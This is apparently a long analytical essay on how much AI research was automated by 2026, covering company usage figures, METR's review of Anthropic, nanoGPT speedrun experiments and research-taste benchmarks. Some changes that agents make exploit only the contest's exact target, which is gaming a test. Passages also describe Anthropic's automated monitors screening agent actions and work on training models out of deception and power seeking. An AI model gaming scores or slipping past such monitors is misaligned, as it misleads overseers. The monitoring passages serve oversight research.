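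OpenAI published its figures in *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September, which also claimed that the company now had an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate. It also includes human direction, so a system could meet it while needing regular help. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher.

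Researchers at the company certainly use agents heavily. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. ("Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.)

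eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, which is different from how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on an approach that fails adds a full day to the total. An agent that finishes a person's day of work in one hour adds an eighth of a day. The models in the previous section need AI labour in units of human work, and running time cannot supply that.

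OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the categories on Epoch AI's list and measured it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output.

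This is decent evidence that planning was still mostly human, but tokens are a poor measure of planning. A program can run to thousands of lines, while the decision to write it may take one paragraph. Even if agents made half of all planning decisions, planning would still be a small part of their output. The company gives more direct evidence in its own description of the work, which says that people choose the priorities, pick the ideas and results worth following up, and decide whether to scale, pause or release systems.

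OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are also much shorter than the few days of work in the definition of the intern.

The figure does not show how much human time the tasks still took, because an intervention can be anything from one clarifying sentence to an afternoon of corrections. It is also a six-month average, and the newest agents may have needed less help. On the other hand, the analysis includes only tasks that researchers chose to delegate and whose outcome the classifier could determine. The sample would therefore exclude much of the work whose success is hard to judge, which is presumably where people intervene most.

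Anthropic reported in June that Claude had succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts a session as a success only if the agent needed no corrections, while OpenAI counts a corrected task as a success with an intervention.

### Tasks that disappear and tasks that appear

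Some of the changes at OpenAI are hard to express as a rating. Several of its teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026 as people took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A list of tasks from 2025 would have included holding office hours, which became unnecessary without being automated.

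Anthropic's index may also leave out work that staff did in February but had given up by July, because its tasks come from July's records. If AI had made most of that work unnecessary, the index understates how much has changed.

Supervising agents has become a job in itself. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system checks transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

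People therefore still do a tiny part of the supervising. Supervising could count as a new human task, since it would hardly exist without the agents, or as a task that Anthropic has almost completely automated. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first lowers the automated share and the second raises it.

### How large the automated share is

The previous section's formula for the ceiling takes a single value for the automated share, α. Anthropic's index gives at least three, depending on the level at which a task counts as automated. The table shows the ceiling for each value as a multiple of what the same people would produce without AI, assuming that they move to the remaining tasks.

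| What counts as automated | α | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works alone (level 5) | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI leads (level 4 or above) | 26% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| AI collaborates (level 3 or above) | 90% | 27 | 100 | 370 |

The definition of automation matters more here than σ. If only tasks AI could do alone count as automated, there were none, and research could not have sped up at all. If collaboration also counts, output could in principle have risen a hundredfold.

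The 90% figure is far too high. The formula assumes that machines can do any amount of an automated task without people, but at level 3 a person has to direct each additional piece of work. The 0% figure is too low, because a task that AI leads takes up less of a person's day than it used to, and the time saved can go to other work. The middle row, which looks the most sensible of the three, leaves out both the supervision that level 4 requires and the time that level 3 saves.

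A better measure would be how much human time each unit of work still takes. Suppose tasks at level 4 take a tenth of the human time they took before AI, tasks at level 3 take half, and the rest take as much as before. With 26% of the work at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below, people would need about 45% of their former time to do the same research, so they could do about 2.2 times as much if everything grew in proportion and nothing else ran short. These time fractions are made up, but a company could find the real ones by recording how long its staff spend on each kind of task.

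The choice of weights is a further problem. A team might spend 50 hours a week on coding, 30 on running experiments and 20 on choosing them. AI then takes over the coding and leaves five hours of review. AI leads 50% of the work if tasks are weighted by the old hours, but only 9% if they are weighted by the new ones, because coding now accounts for five hours out of 55. This second figure falls further as AI gets better at coding. The old weights, however, still give half the total to work that has become almost trivial. Statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods that people gradually stop buying. An index of research automation would be easier to interpret if it were published with both sets of weights.

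Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mainly capability benchmarks, may not reflect automation in the real world. They propose metrics that include capital's share of AI R&D spending, which rises as a company spends more on computing relative to salaries, and how researchers divide their time. The spending share comes from company accounts, so no human or AI has to rate tasks. It could still understate automation, since a laboratory that had automated nearly everything might pay a great deal to the few people who did the rest.

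### METR's review of Anthropic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Toner and colleagues warned in January that the public's knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. METR's report of 5 November 2026 is a partial exception. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, internal data, and results from unreleased models.

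The staff told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI's assistance rather than through fully autonomous work, although there were signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the finding in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". The finding fits an index with nothing at level 5, but it is only weakly independent support because it relies partly on interviews with people at the company that produced the index.

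METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In March, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, whose median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that by October, users of the best internal model put their productivity multiplier at around 12, on average, in informal Slack polls.

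The gap between 12 and 2 is not a reliable measure of how much the holdouts slow research, because it could have several causes. A gap like this would appear if AI sped up most of a researcher's tasks enormously and the rest hardly at all, but also if experiment compute were short or staff used AI for extra work of little value. The estimates may also simply be wrong. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because a faster individual is not the same as a faster company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines Anthropic's February risk report, had already cited research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

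Companies' reports can understate the acceleration of AI research as well as exaggerate it. METR reviewed the risk report that Anthropic published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Companies have incentives in both directions. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like speed. But its safety policy also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A company in that position might prefer to report a lower figure.

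Outsiders cannot settle the matter by reading METR's report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. McCandlish accepts that the removal makes the work harder to check, but defends it by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He may well be right, and if so, the best evidence about holdout tasks will often be what companies have most reason to withhold.

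### Whether engineering went first

When David Owen interviewed AI researchers for Epoch AI in 2024, they expected AI to automate engineering before idea generation. By 2026, this order had broadly held. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code by May 2026. At OpenAI, agents started the year mainly writing code and then took on more of the troubleshooting and monitoring, while planning remained a very small part of their work.

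The order looks less tidy within each kind of work. Anthropic describes how its engineers' responsibilities grow with experience. A new engineer fixes a broken export button. A more experienced one finds out why a network slows down under heavy load, and chooses how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the middle kind of work, taking vague engineering problems and working out how to solve them. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to a single obscure setting in about two hours. This would normally have taken a person two to three days.

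The large remaining gaps are in choosing goals, and Anthropic finds them in both engineering and research. The 2024 forecast was right about what would be automated first, but "engineering" was too broad a category. It includes deciding what to build, which people still do, and reviewing the resulting code, which could hold up everything else.

Research was also too broad a category, because AI contributed ideas as well as engineering. In the *TasteVal* tests, the best model beat the human experts at designing experiments. In an Anthropic test, models often picked a better next step than researchers who had gone off course. In April, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, proposing their own hypotheses and designing every experiment, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

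The inventories do not show whether generating ideas is still a human task. Epoch AI's list puts coming up with research ideas in the design phase and choosing among projects in the decision phase. OpenAI reports that planning made up very little of its agents' output, but agents can propose hundreds of ideas without helping to decide which one the company pursues. Only experiments can show whether those ideas are any good.

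## Idea generation: the nanoGPT speedrun and automated experiments

The nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a public history of which research ideas worked and who had them. The researcher Keller Jordan started it in 2024. Everyone uses eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same accuracy at predicting unseen web text. Contestants can change nearly everything else, including the model's design and the way it learns. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

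### Human and AI ideas on one list

Each record comes with its code and usually an explanation of the change, so anyone can see how much time an idea saved and often where it came from. The same test applies to ideas from people and from AI. However, the list leaves out failed attempts and rarely shows what resources the successful ones took. The model is also tiny, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so an idea that speeds up its training may not help a large model.

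In April 2026, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Together, the records made training 31 times faster. Speedups multiply, so this total splits into a factor of 6.7 from techniques that contestants took directly from elsewhere, 3.0 from techniques they adapted, and 1.6 from ideas they invented. One contestant made training 30% faster by switching to a newly released software tool. Most of the progress therefore required no new concept from the contestants, although someone had to invent the techniques they borrowed.

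The deepest invention was Muon, which set the third record in October 2024. Muon is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. It rebalances each change so that a few directions do not dominate, and it cut training time by 21%.

The official history credits four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, to an AI agent working with a person. The table compares two of them with three human ideas.

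| Record | Idea | Source | Training time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Muon, a new optimiser | Human | 21% |
| 11 | Passing signals from early layers straight to later ones, a pattern from image models | Human | 8% |
| 58 | Paired Head Attention, a new way for the model to relate words to each other | Human | 3.1% |
| 32 | Replacing slow loops with faster library calls | AI agent (Hiverge) | about 1.2% |
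| 60 | Merging two operations on the chip to avoid storing the result in between | AI agent (Locus) | about 0.9% |

The gap between 21% and 1% exaggerates the difference between people and AI. When Muon appeared, training still took half an hour and large savings were easier to find. From about record 19 to record 82, the average record saved only about 1.3%. METR thinks four cases are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than recent human ones. One agent also found a bug that people had missed for months, in which the software silently ignored a setting.

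On the other hand, the contest understates Muon's value. The developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have since adopted it, whereas a faster library call in one program is useful only in that program.

### METR's experiment

The record list does not show how much effort went into the AI contributions, so in July METR (2026) gave agents a known budget and compared their progress with what people could achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person only below that budget.

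METR first had to estimate the cost of human progress. It interviewed two of the most prolific contestants about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours and saved 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and the discussion around it, then scaled those estimates up because the model had underestimated the six known cases. The scaled estimates came to about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

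Most of those hours went into ideas that failed. One contestant spent about three days over Christmas trying some 30 ideas, and the one that worked became Paired Head Attention. The estimate also leaves out general thinking. One of the two people METR interviewed estimated that he spent about 500 hours on this over a year, which would add about 28 hours to each of his 18 records and roughly double the time estimated for them.

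METR then ran six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.8. The models started from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000, including the cost of chips for its experiments.

When METR repeated the tests, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 saved about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The four models with real gains had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. At $2,500 for each 1% saved, people would have saved about 4% with the full $10,000.

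The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes that the two best models made, and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The best idea came from GPT-5.5, which timed the steps of its own training runs and rewrote the way the program loads data. The maintainer described much of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5's roughly 650 variants were mostly different combinations of a few settings. Some changes, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required accuracy, worked only for the contest's exact target.

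The dollar figures are less reliable than the percentages. If people could save 1% for $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, it would rise to $14,400. The agents also ran experiments inefficiently, which accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better setup to make the same gains cheaper but not much larger.

### Autoresearch

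Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had tried a simpler experiment, which he called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent edited a 630-line training program, trained a small model for about five minutes, and kept the change if the model improved. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped. Together they made training a larger model 11% faster, reducing the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80 (adlrocha, *Auto-research*).

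Most of Karpathy's examples were small adjustments, such as new values for the optimiser's constants. One was a different random seed, where any gain is luck rather than the result of an idea. But the agent also identified a group of parameters that had no regularisation, a standard guard against overfitting. Karpathy had tuned the program himself without finding these improvements.

Some critics said that autoresearch was just AutoML, a kind of automated search that AI companies had used for years. Karpathy replied that one of the older methods was useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code and learn from earlier experiments. Kahn explains that AutoML tends to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms. The difference is real, but an ordinary tuning program could have found many of the changes that autoresearch kept.

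About 3% of the agent's attempts succeeded, which is close to the one in 30 that the speedrun contestant managed over Christmas. However, the agent's successes gained about 0.6% each, compared with 3.1% for Paired Head Attention. This is one anecdote from a different program, so it is only weak evidence that the agent's advantage was the number of ideas it could try. That advantage depends on quick tests. If each attempt had taken a day instead of five minutes, 700 attempts in a row would have taken almost two years.

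### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare ideas to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple but picks slowly. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low ones. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

λ × e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ) × e^(−hH)

H and A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and h and a are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, where spending on agents has no effect.

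As a made-up example, suppose that agents can reach 30% of the ideas for improving a program. Each $1,000 spent on agents finds about 10% of the remaining ideas within their reach, while each $1,000 spent on people finds about 1% of all the remaining ideas. The first $1,000 finds nearly three times as many ideas if it is spent on agents. But agents find fewer new ideas as they use up the ones within their reach. After $13,500, they have found 22% of all the ideas, and from then on, money spent on people finds more. Another $13,500 would find a further 6% of all the ideas if spent on agents and 10% if spent on people.

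A laboratory should therefore spend on agents first and then go back to people, who continue at the same proportional rate as before. When a better AI model arrives, λ rises and agents can find new ideas, so the laboratory should spend on agents again. Progress comes in jumps, whereas in the standard models of AI-assisted research, better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. Apple-picking also explains why running an agent twice is not worth twice as much: the second run looks for ideas that the first has already found.

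A laboratory should switch from agents back to people well before its spending reaches the expenditure horizon. In the example, people who started with the same budget would overtake the agents only at about $34,000, but a laboratory that waited until then to switch would have wasted a lot of money on agents.

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, gives a reason to expect such a sharp fall in returns. Agents can generally either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

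Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the model leaves out several things that matter in a real laboratory. It covers agents working alone, so it ignores how much they help the people who use them. It assumes that thinking is the only constraint, although experiments also need scarce computing power. Nobody in the model can direct a search towards the most promising branches. The tree is fixed, whereas in a real laboratory a human discovery can create new work for agents.

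Another problem is that the model defines a low apple as whatever an agent can pick. If an agent found the next Muon tomorrow, Muon-like ideas would turn out to have been low apples. So the model can describe why returns fall, but it can't predict which ideas will stay out of reach. Predicting that requires a separate measure of depth, such as METR's classification of the speedrun records.

Cunningham and Shetty also describe a version in which the robot grows taller as it picks more apples. Its growth sustains itself only if there are enough apples just above its reach for each increase in height to produce a larger increase in the next generation.

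### Newer models and larger budgets

The AI company Prime Intellect tested two agents, one using GPT-5.5 and the other Opus 4.7, on a different version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of time and keeps the model's design fixed. The company's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that the agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

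Both agents mostly combined and tuned methods that people had published. In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on its starting point. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of work up to April 2026, finds more broadly that AI-generated ideas often look worse once someone implements them.

The agents improved again after people posted new methods, including a variant of Muon that appeared during the trial. The apple-picking model leaves out this effect, which could matter a great deal. If every human concept gives agents dozens of things to tune and combine, a small amount of human work could support a large amount of machine work. The machine work would also slow down if people stopped producing new concepts.

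*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later test by Prime Intellect, shows how quickly agents can improve. It covers 153 runs with 18 models, none of which had internet access. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Anthropic's newer Fable 5 closed 82%. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR had not tested Fable 5, so METR's gains of 1–1.5% may already be out of date.

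This was an easier test than METR's, because people had already found improvements well beyond the starting point and the agents could rediscover them. Some models may also have memorized these improvements, since Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could both name specific past speedrun records when METR asked. Even so, no run produced a fundamentally new method. The models found similar ideas, and the best models did better mainly because they ran and interpreted their experiments more carefully.

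At least one automated system has improved on a speedrun record by more than METR's agents did. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claims the best results on three benchmarks, including the speed of training small models. According to Wang (2026), the system cut the speedrun time from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, about 3%. At METR's rate, people would spend about $7,500 to save 3%, so the system was cheaper only if it cost less than that to run.

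### Ideas for fixing alignment failures

The speedrun covers only one kind of research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (here, abandoning the truth to agree with a user). People had chosen the ten behaviours and the tests for them.

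For each failure, five agents built on Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, and trained a small model with it for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could see each other's results before trying again. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen.

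Chen and colleagues then asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. Each had at least a year of experience and had written a paper on one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. Running the five agents for that long cost about $130, excluding the chips for training, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

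Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test their ideas and improve them. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If the agents worked at a steady pace for the full 48 hours, they made about 20 attempts before they overtook the best human idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the model without damaging its other abilities, so the agents had nothing to beat. The result is therefore good evidence that repeated trial and error beats a single careful guess, but weak evidence that the agents had better ideas to begin with.

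A second experiment tested whether starting from a human idea helped the agents. Thirty runs started from one, and 30 let the agents choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. Both still drew on human ideas, since all the agents had read the same human research beforehand and their methods relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods built on a single approach from a 2023 paper. In a separate trial, removing the survey of earlier research lowered the agents' score from 29.4% to 20.7%, although each figure comes from only one run.

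Chen and colleagues also ran two searches in which an AI judge rejected any method that was not novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. Unlike Prime Intellect's agents, these searches still found methods that worked at least as well on the main tests. In longer simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. An AI judge's novelty score is a poor guide to whether a method contains a new concept, but the human scores suggest that most researchers' ideas are not very original either.

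### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics shows a similar pattern. Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems, ranging from neglected puzzles to famous conjectures. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty in April 2026, said that people had solved about fifty of them with AI's help and that some six hundred remained. He thought AI was very good at working through the long tail and solving the easiest problems, but much worse at partial progress, such as identifying an intermediate result that others could build on. He expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more, which fits the apple-picking model. His count predates the summer's models, so it is better evidence for the order in which AI solves problems than for where it will stop.

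### Whether idea generation is a holdout

Idea generation as a whole is not a holdout task. When a problem has a clear score and a test takes minutes, agents can generate useful ideas for much less than people charge. They can also make large gains without a new concept. Cunningham and Shetty describe an AI system that made one chip program more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled those of the best human entries but was better executed.

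New concepts such as Muon are a more plausible holdout, because none of the automated speedrun experiments produced one. The evidence is still limited, because people rarely have such ideas either. Only one of the first 20 speedrun records was an invention, and METR's AI-assisted estimates suggest that an invented idea took people about eight times as much work per 1% saved as a borrowed one. A few weeks of agent runs could easily miss something that a whole community finds once or twice a year. Prime Intellect's 10,000 runs make rarity a less convincing explanation, but most of those runs tuned or recombined known methods.

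Agents also lose much of their advantage when ideas are expensive to test, even if the ideas are ordinary. Cunningham and Shetty expect this problem in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, where finding out whether a change works at full scale can cost a great deal. A laboratory cannot afford to try 700 changes this way, so someone has to choose the few worth testing.

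## Research taste: choosing which experiment to run

Choosing well among possible experiments takes research taste. Parv Mahajan and colleagues, who built the benchmark *TastyBench* in December 2025, define taste broadly as the intuition and judgement that guide open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Their definition follows the AI researchers Chris Olah and Neel Nanda.

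*Does AI speed up research?* contrasts two views of research taste. Richard Hamming of Bell Labs thought that groundbreaking research takes courage and an aesthetic sense, which are hard to teach. Nanda describes taste in terms of training data, as something people learn from examples. If Nanda is right, AI systems could learn it too, given enough examples.

Such a broad skill is hard to test as a whole, so researchers test parts of it. For example, the team that tries a different order for its training text can predict whether the new order will help before running anything. If the first result is puzzling, the team has to choose a next step, and if the new order helps a small model, the team has to decide whether to scale it up. Someone also had to decide that the order of the text was worth studying. Mahajan and colleagues call this last ability strategic taste, and the design and interpretation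 of experiments tactical taste.

### Why taste is slow to learn

A programmer usually finds out within minutes whether a bug fix worked, but a researcher may not find out for a year whether they chose a good problem. Someone who finishes two projects a year sees only 20 outcomes in a decade, and each also depends on luck, colleagues and the chips available.

Feedback from single experiments comes sooner, but it is noisy, so a short record is a poor guide to which hunches to trust. Suppose one researcher's experiments succeed one time in five and another's one time in 20. After ten experiments each, the better researcher has an 11% chance of no successes, and the worse one has a 40% chance of at least one.

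Researchers also write little about how they choose experiments. Papers mostly report what worked. An idea that someone dropped after five minutes' thought rarely appears anywhere, so neither students nor language models can learn from the decision.

Experts' ratings could fill some of the gap, but experts often disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. At first their preferences agreed only about 53% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only the ratings they felt strongly about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

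### What weak taste costs

The cost of weak taste depends mainly on how much computing power each experiment needs. The average cost of one success is

cost per success = (compute per experiment + labour per experiment) / success rate

If one in five experiments chosen by a person succeeds, and one in 20 chosen by an AI system does, the AI system needs four times as much experiment compute per success. Writing the code faster doesn't change that ratio.

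Whether the ratio matters depends on the labour saved. Suppose a chip costs $2.50 an hour and a researcher $120, roughly the prices Oliver Jaffe and Dane Sherburn used for TasteVal. The researcher spends two hours choosing each experiment and eight hours coding and watching it. An AI system does all of this for $20 per experiment. The table gives the cost per success for three ways of dividing the work.

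| Compute per experiment | Person does everything | Person chooses, AI does the rest | AI does everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chip-hour ($2.50) | $6,000 | $1,300 | $450 |
| 100 chip-hours ($250) | $7,250 | $2,550 | $5,400 |
| 10,000 chip-hours ($25,000) | $131,000 | $126,000 | $500,000 |

With one-hour experiments, the laboratory should let the AI system choose many experiments, even though it chooses badly. Above about 24 chip-hours per experiment, it should pay a person to choose. In the bottom row, paying the person makes up about 1% of the total cost, but leaving the choice to the AI system would quadruple that total. Research taste can therefore remain a holdout in expensive research long after AI has taken it over in cheap research.

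*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an essay from early 2025, goes further and argues that a shortage of chips limits AI laboratories more than a shortage of researchers, so AI researchers are not worth running until their ideas are better than the best person's. This is nearly true in the bottom row, where an AI system with the person's taste would save less than 5%, but not in the top row, where it would save 98%.

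Running many experiments at once saves time but not compute. An AI system that runs 20 experiments in parallel has a 64% chance of at least one success in the time that one experiment takes. A person who runs five in a row has a 67% chance, but needs up to five times as long. For a laboratory with idle chips and a deadline, an AI system with weak taste that runs many experiments at once could be the better choice.

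Small pilot experiments also save compute, if their results hold at full scale. Suppose a pilot uses a hundredth of the compute of a full experiment and lets through 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. Out of 100 ideas from the AI system, four of the five good ones and 19 of the 95 bad ones pass. The laboratory needs the compute of about six full experiments per success instead of 20, almost as few as the person needs without pilots. If the pilots let through half of the bad ideas, it needs about 13. The person can use pilots too, and would need only about two full experiments' worth of compute per success with the more accurate ones.

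Weak taste also makes more of the apparent successes false. Suppose one failed experiment in 20 looks like a success by chance. The person, who has 4 failures for each real success, gets 0.2 false successes per real one. The AI system, which has 19, gets 0.95, so about half of its apparent successes are false. Someone then has to repeat the experiments to find out which successes are real.

### Predicting results

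A researcher who could predict every result would hardly need to run experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that reads about two ideas, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety training, and predicts with 63.6% accuracy which will score better on a set of benchmarks.

A predictor this accurate would save a modest number of experiments. If the AI system in the example came up with ideas in pairs and used the predictor to pick one from each pair, its success rate would rise from 5% to about 6.3%, so it would need 16 experiments per success instead of 20.

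Training can improve this part of taste. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models (8 billion parameters) fine-tuned on pairs of ideas with known results predicted the winning idea better than frontier models did. A laboratory that keeps good records of its own experiments, including failures, would have much better training data than published papers provide.

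Jaffe and Sherburn tested a harder version, in which models had to predict the score itself, on 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The models could see the earlier experiments in the same run and their scores. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

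### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in research by comparing their choices with those of its own researchers. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to each of these moments and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better.

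Anthropic tested nine models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each figure could be off by eight or nine percentage points by chance, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Neither figure means that the model had better taste than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had gone wrong. It ran the same test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a tenth of a researcher's steps were detours, these rates would put Mythos Preview ahead at roughly a quarter of all steps. It would be ahead at half of them only if more than two thirds were detours. (This is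 a rough calculation, since the 20% is not specific to Mythos Preview.)

The judge could also see where the researcher's step had led, but not where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody carried it out. That suggestion might also have reached a dead end. A fairer test would continue the session from both suggestions and compare the results. This would take more resources, but the agents that do most of the work at Anthropic could presumably run it.

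The test is still good evidence that a model could give a useful second opinion. But to benefit, a researcher would have to know when to take the advice, and a detour presumably looked reasonable at the time.

### Designing a series of experiments

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn followed the models' choices of experiment through to their results. The model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a second AI system, always Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The tested model then designs the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Using the same coder for every model separates taste from coding ability.

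For comparison, 24 human experts worked with the same coder under the same limits, with at least two on each of the eight problems. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each problem became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the compute the baseline needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed. A model that reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has a multiplier of 2. In the worked example above, the AI system's multiplier would be a quarter.

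Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models tested, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. So at this scale, a person's taste is no longer worth the money on problems that someone else has chosen and can score quickly.

The trend is harder to interpret. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of speeding up. This may be because scores level off during a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours gaining the last 5% of the score, a slightly better model can reach the same score in half the time, which doubles its multiplier. If so, the saving in compute is real, but the three-month figure could exaggerate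 how fast the models' judgement is improving.

Models can also partly make up for weak taste by thinking longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4 and its cost rose by 53%, although the uncertainty range for the multiplier's increase includes no gain.

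The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This weakness would matter more when deciding what to scale up, because a laboratory that mistakes noise for progress could waste a large training run. TasteVal runs on a single chip and does not test such decisions, and a public test of them would be very expensive.

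### Choosing a problem

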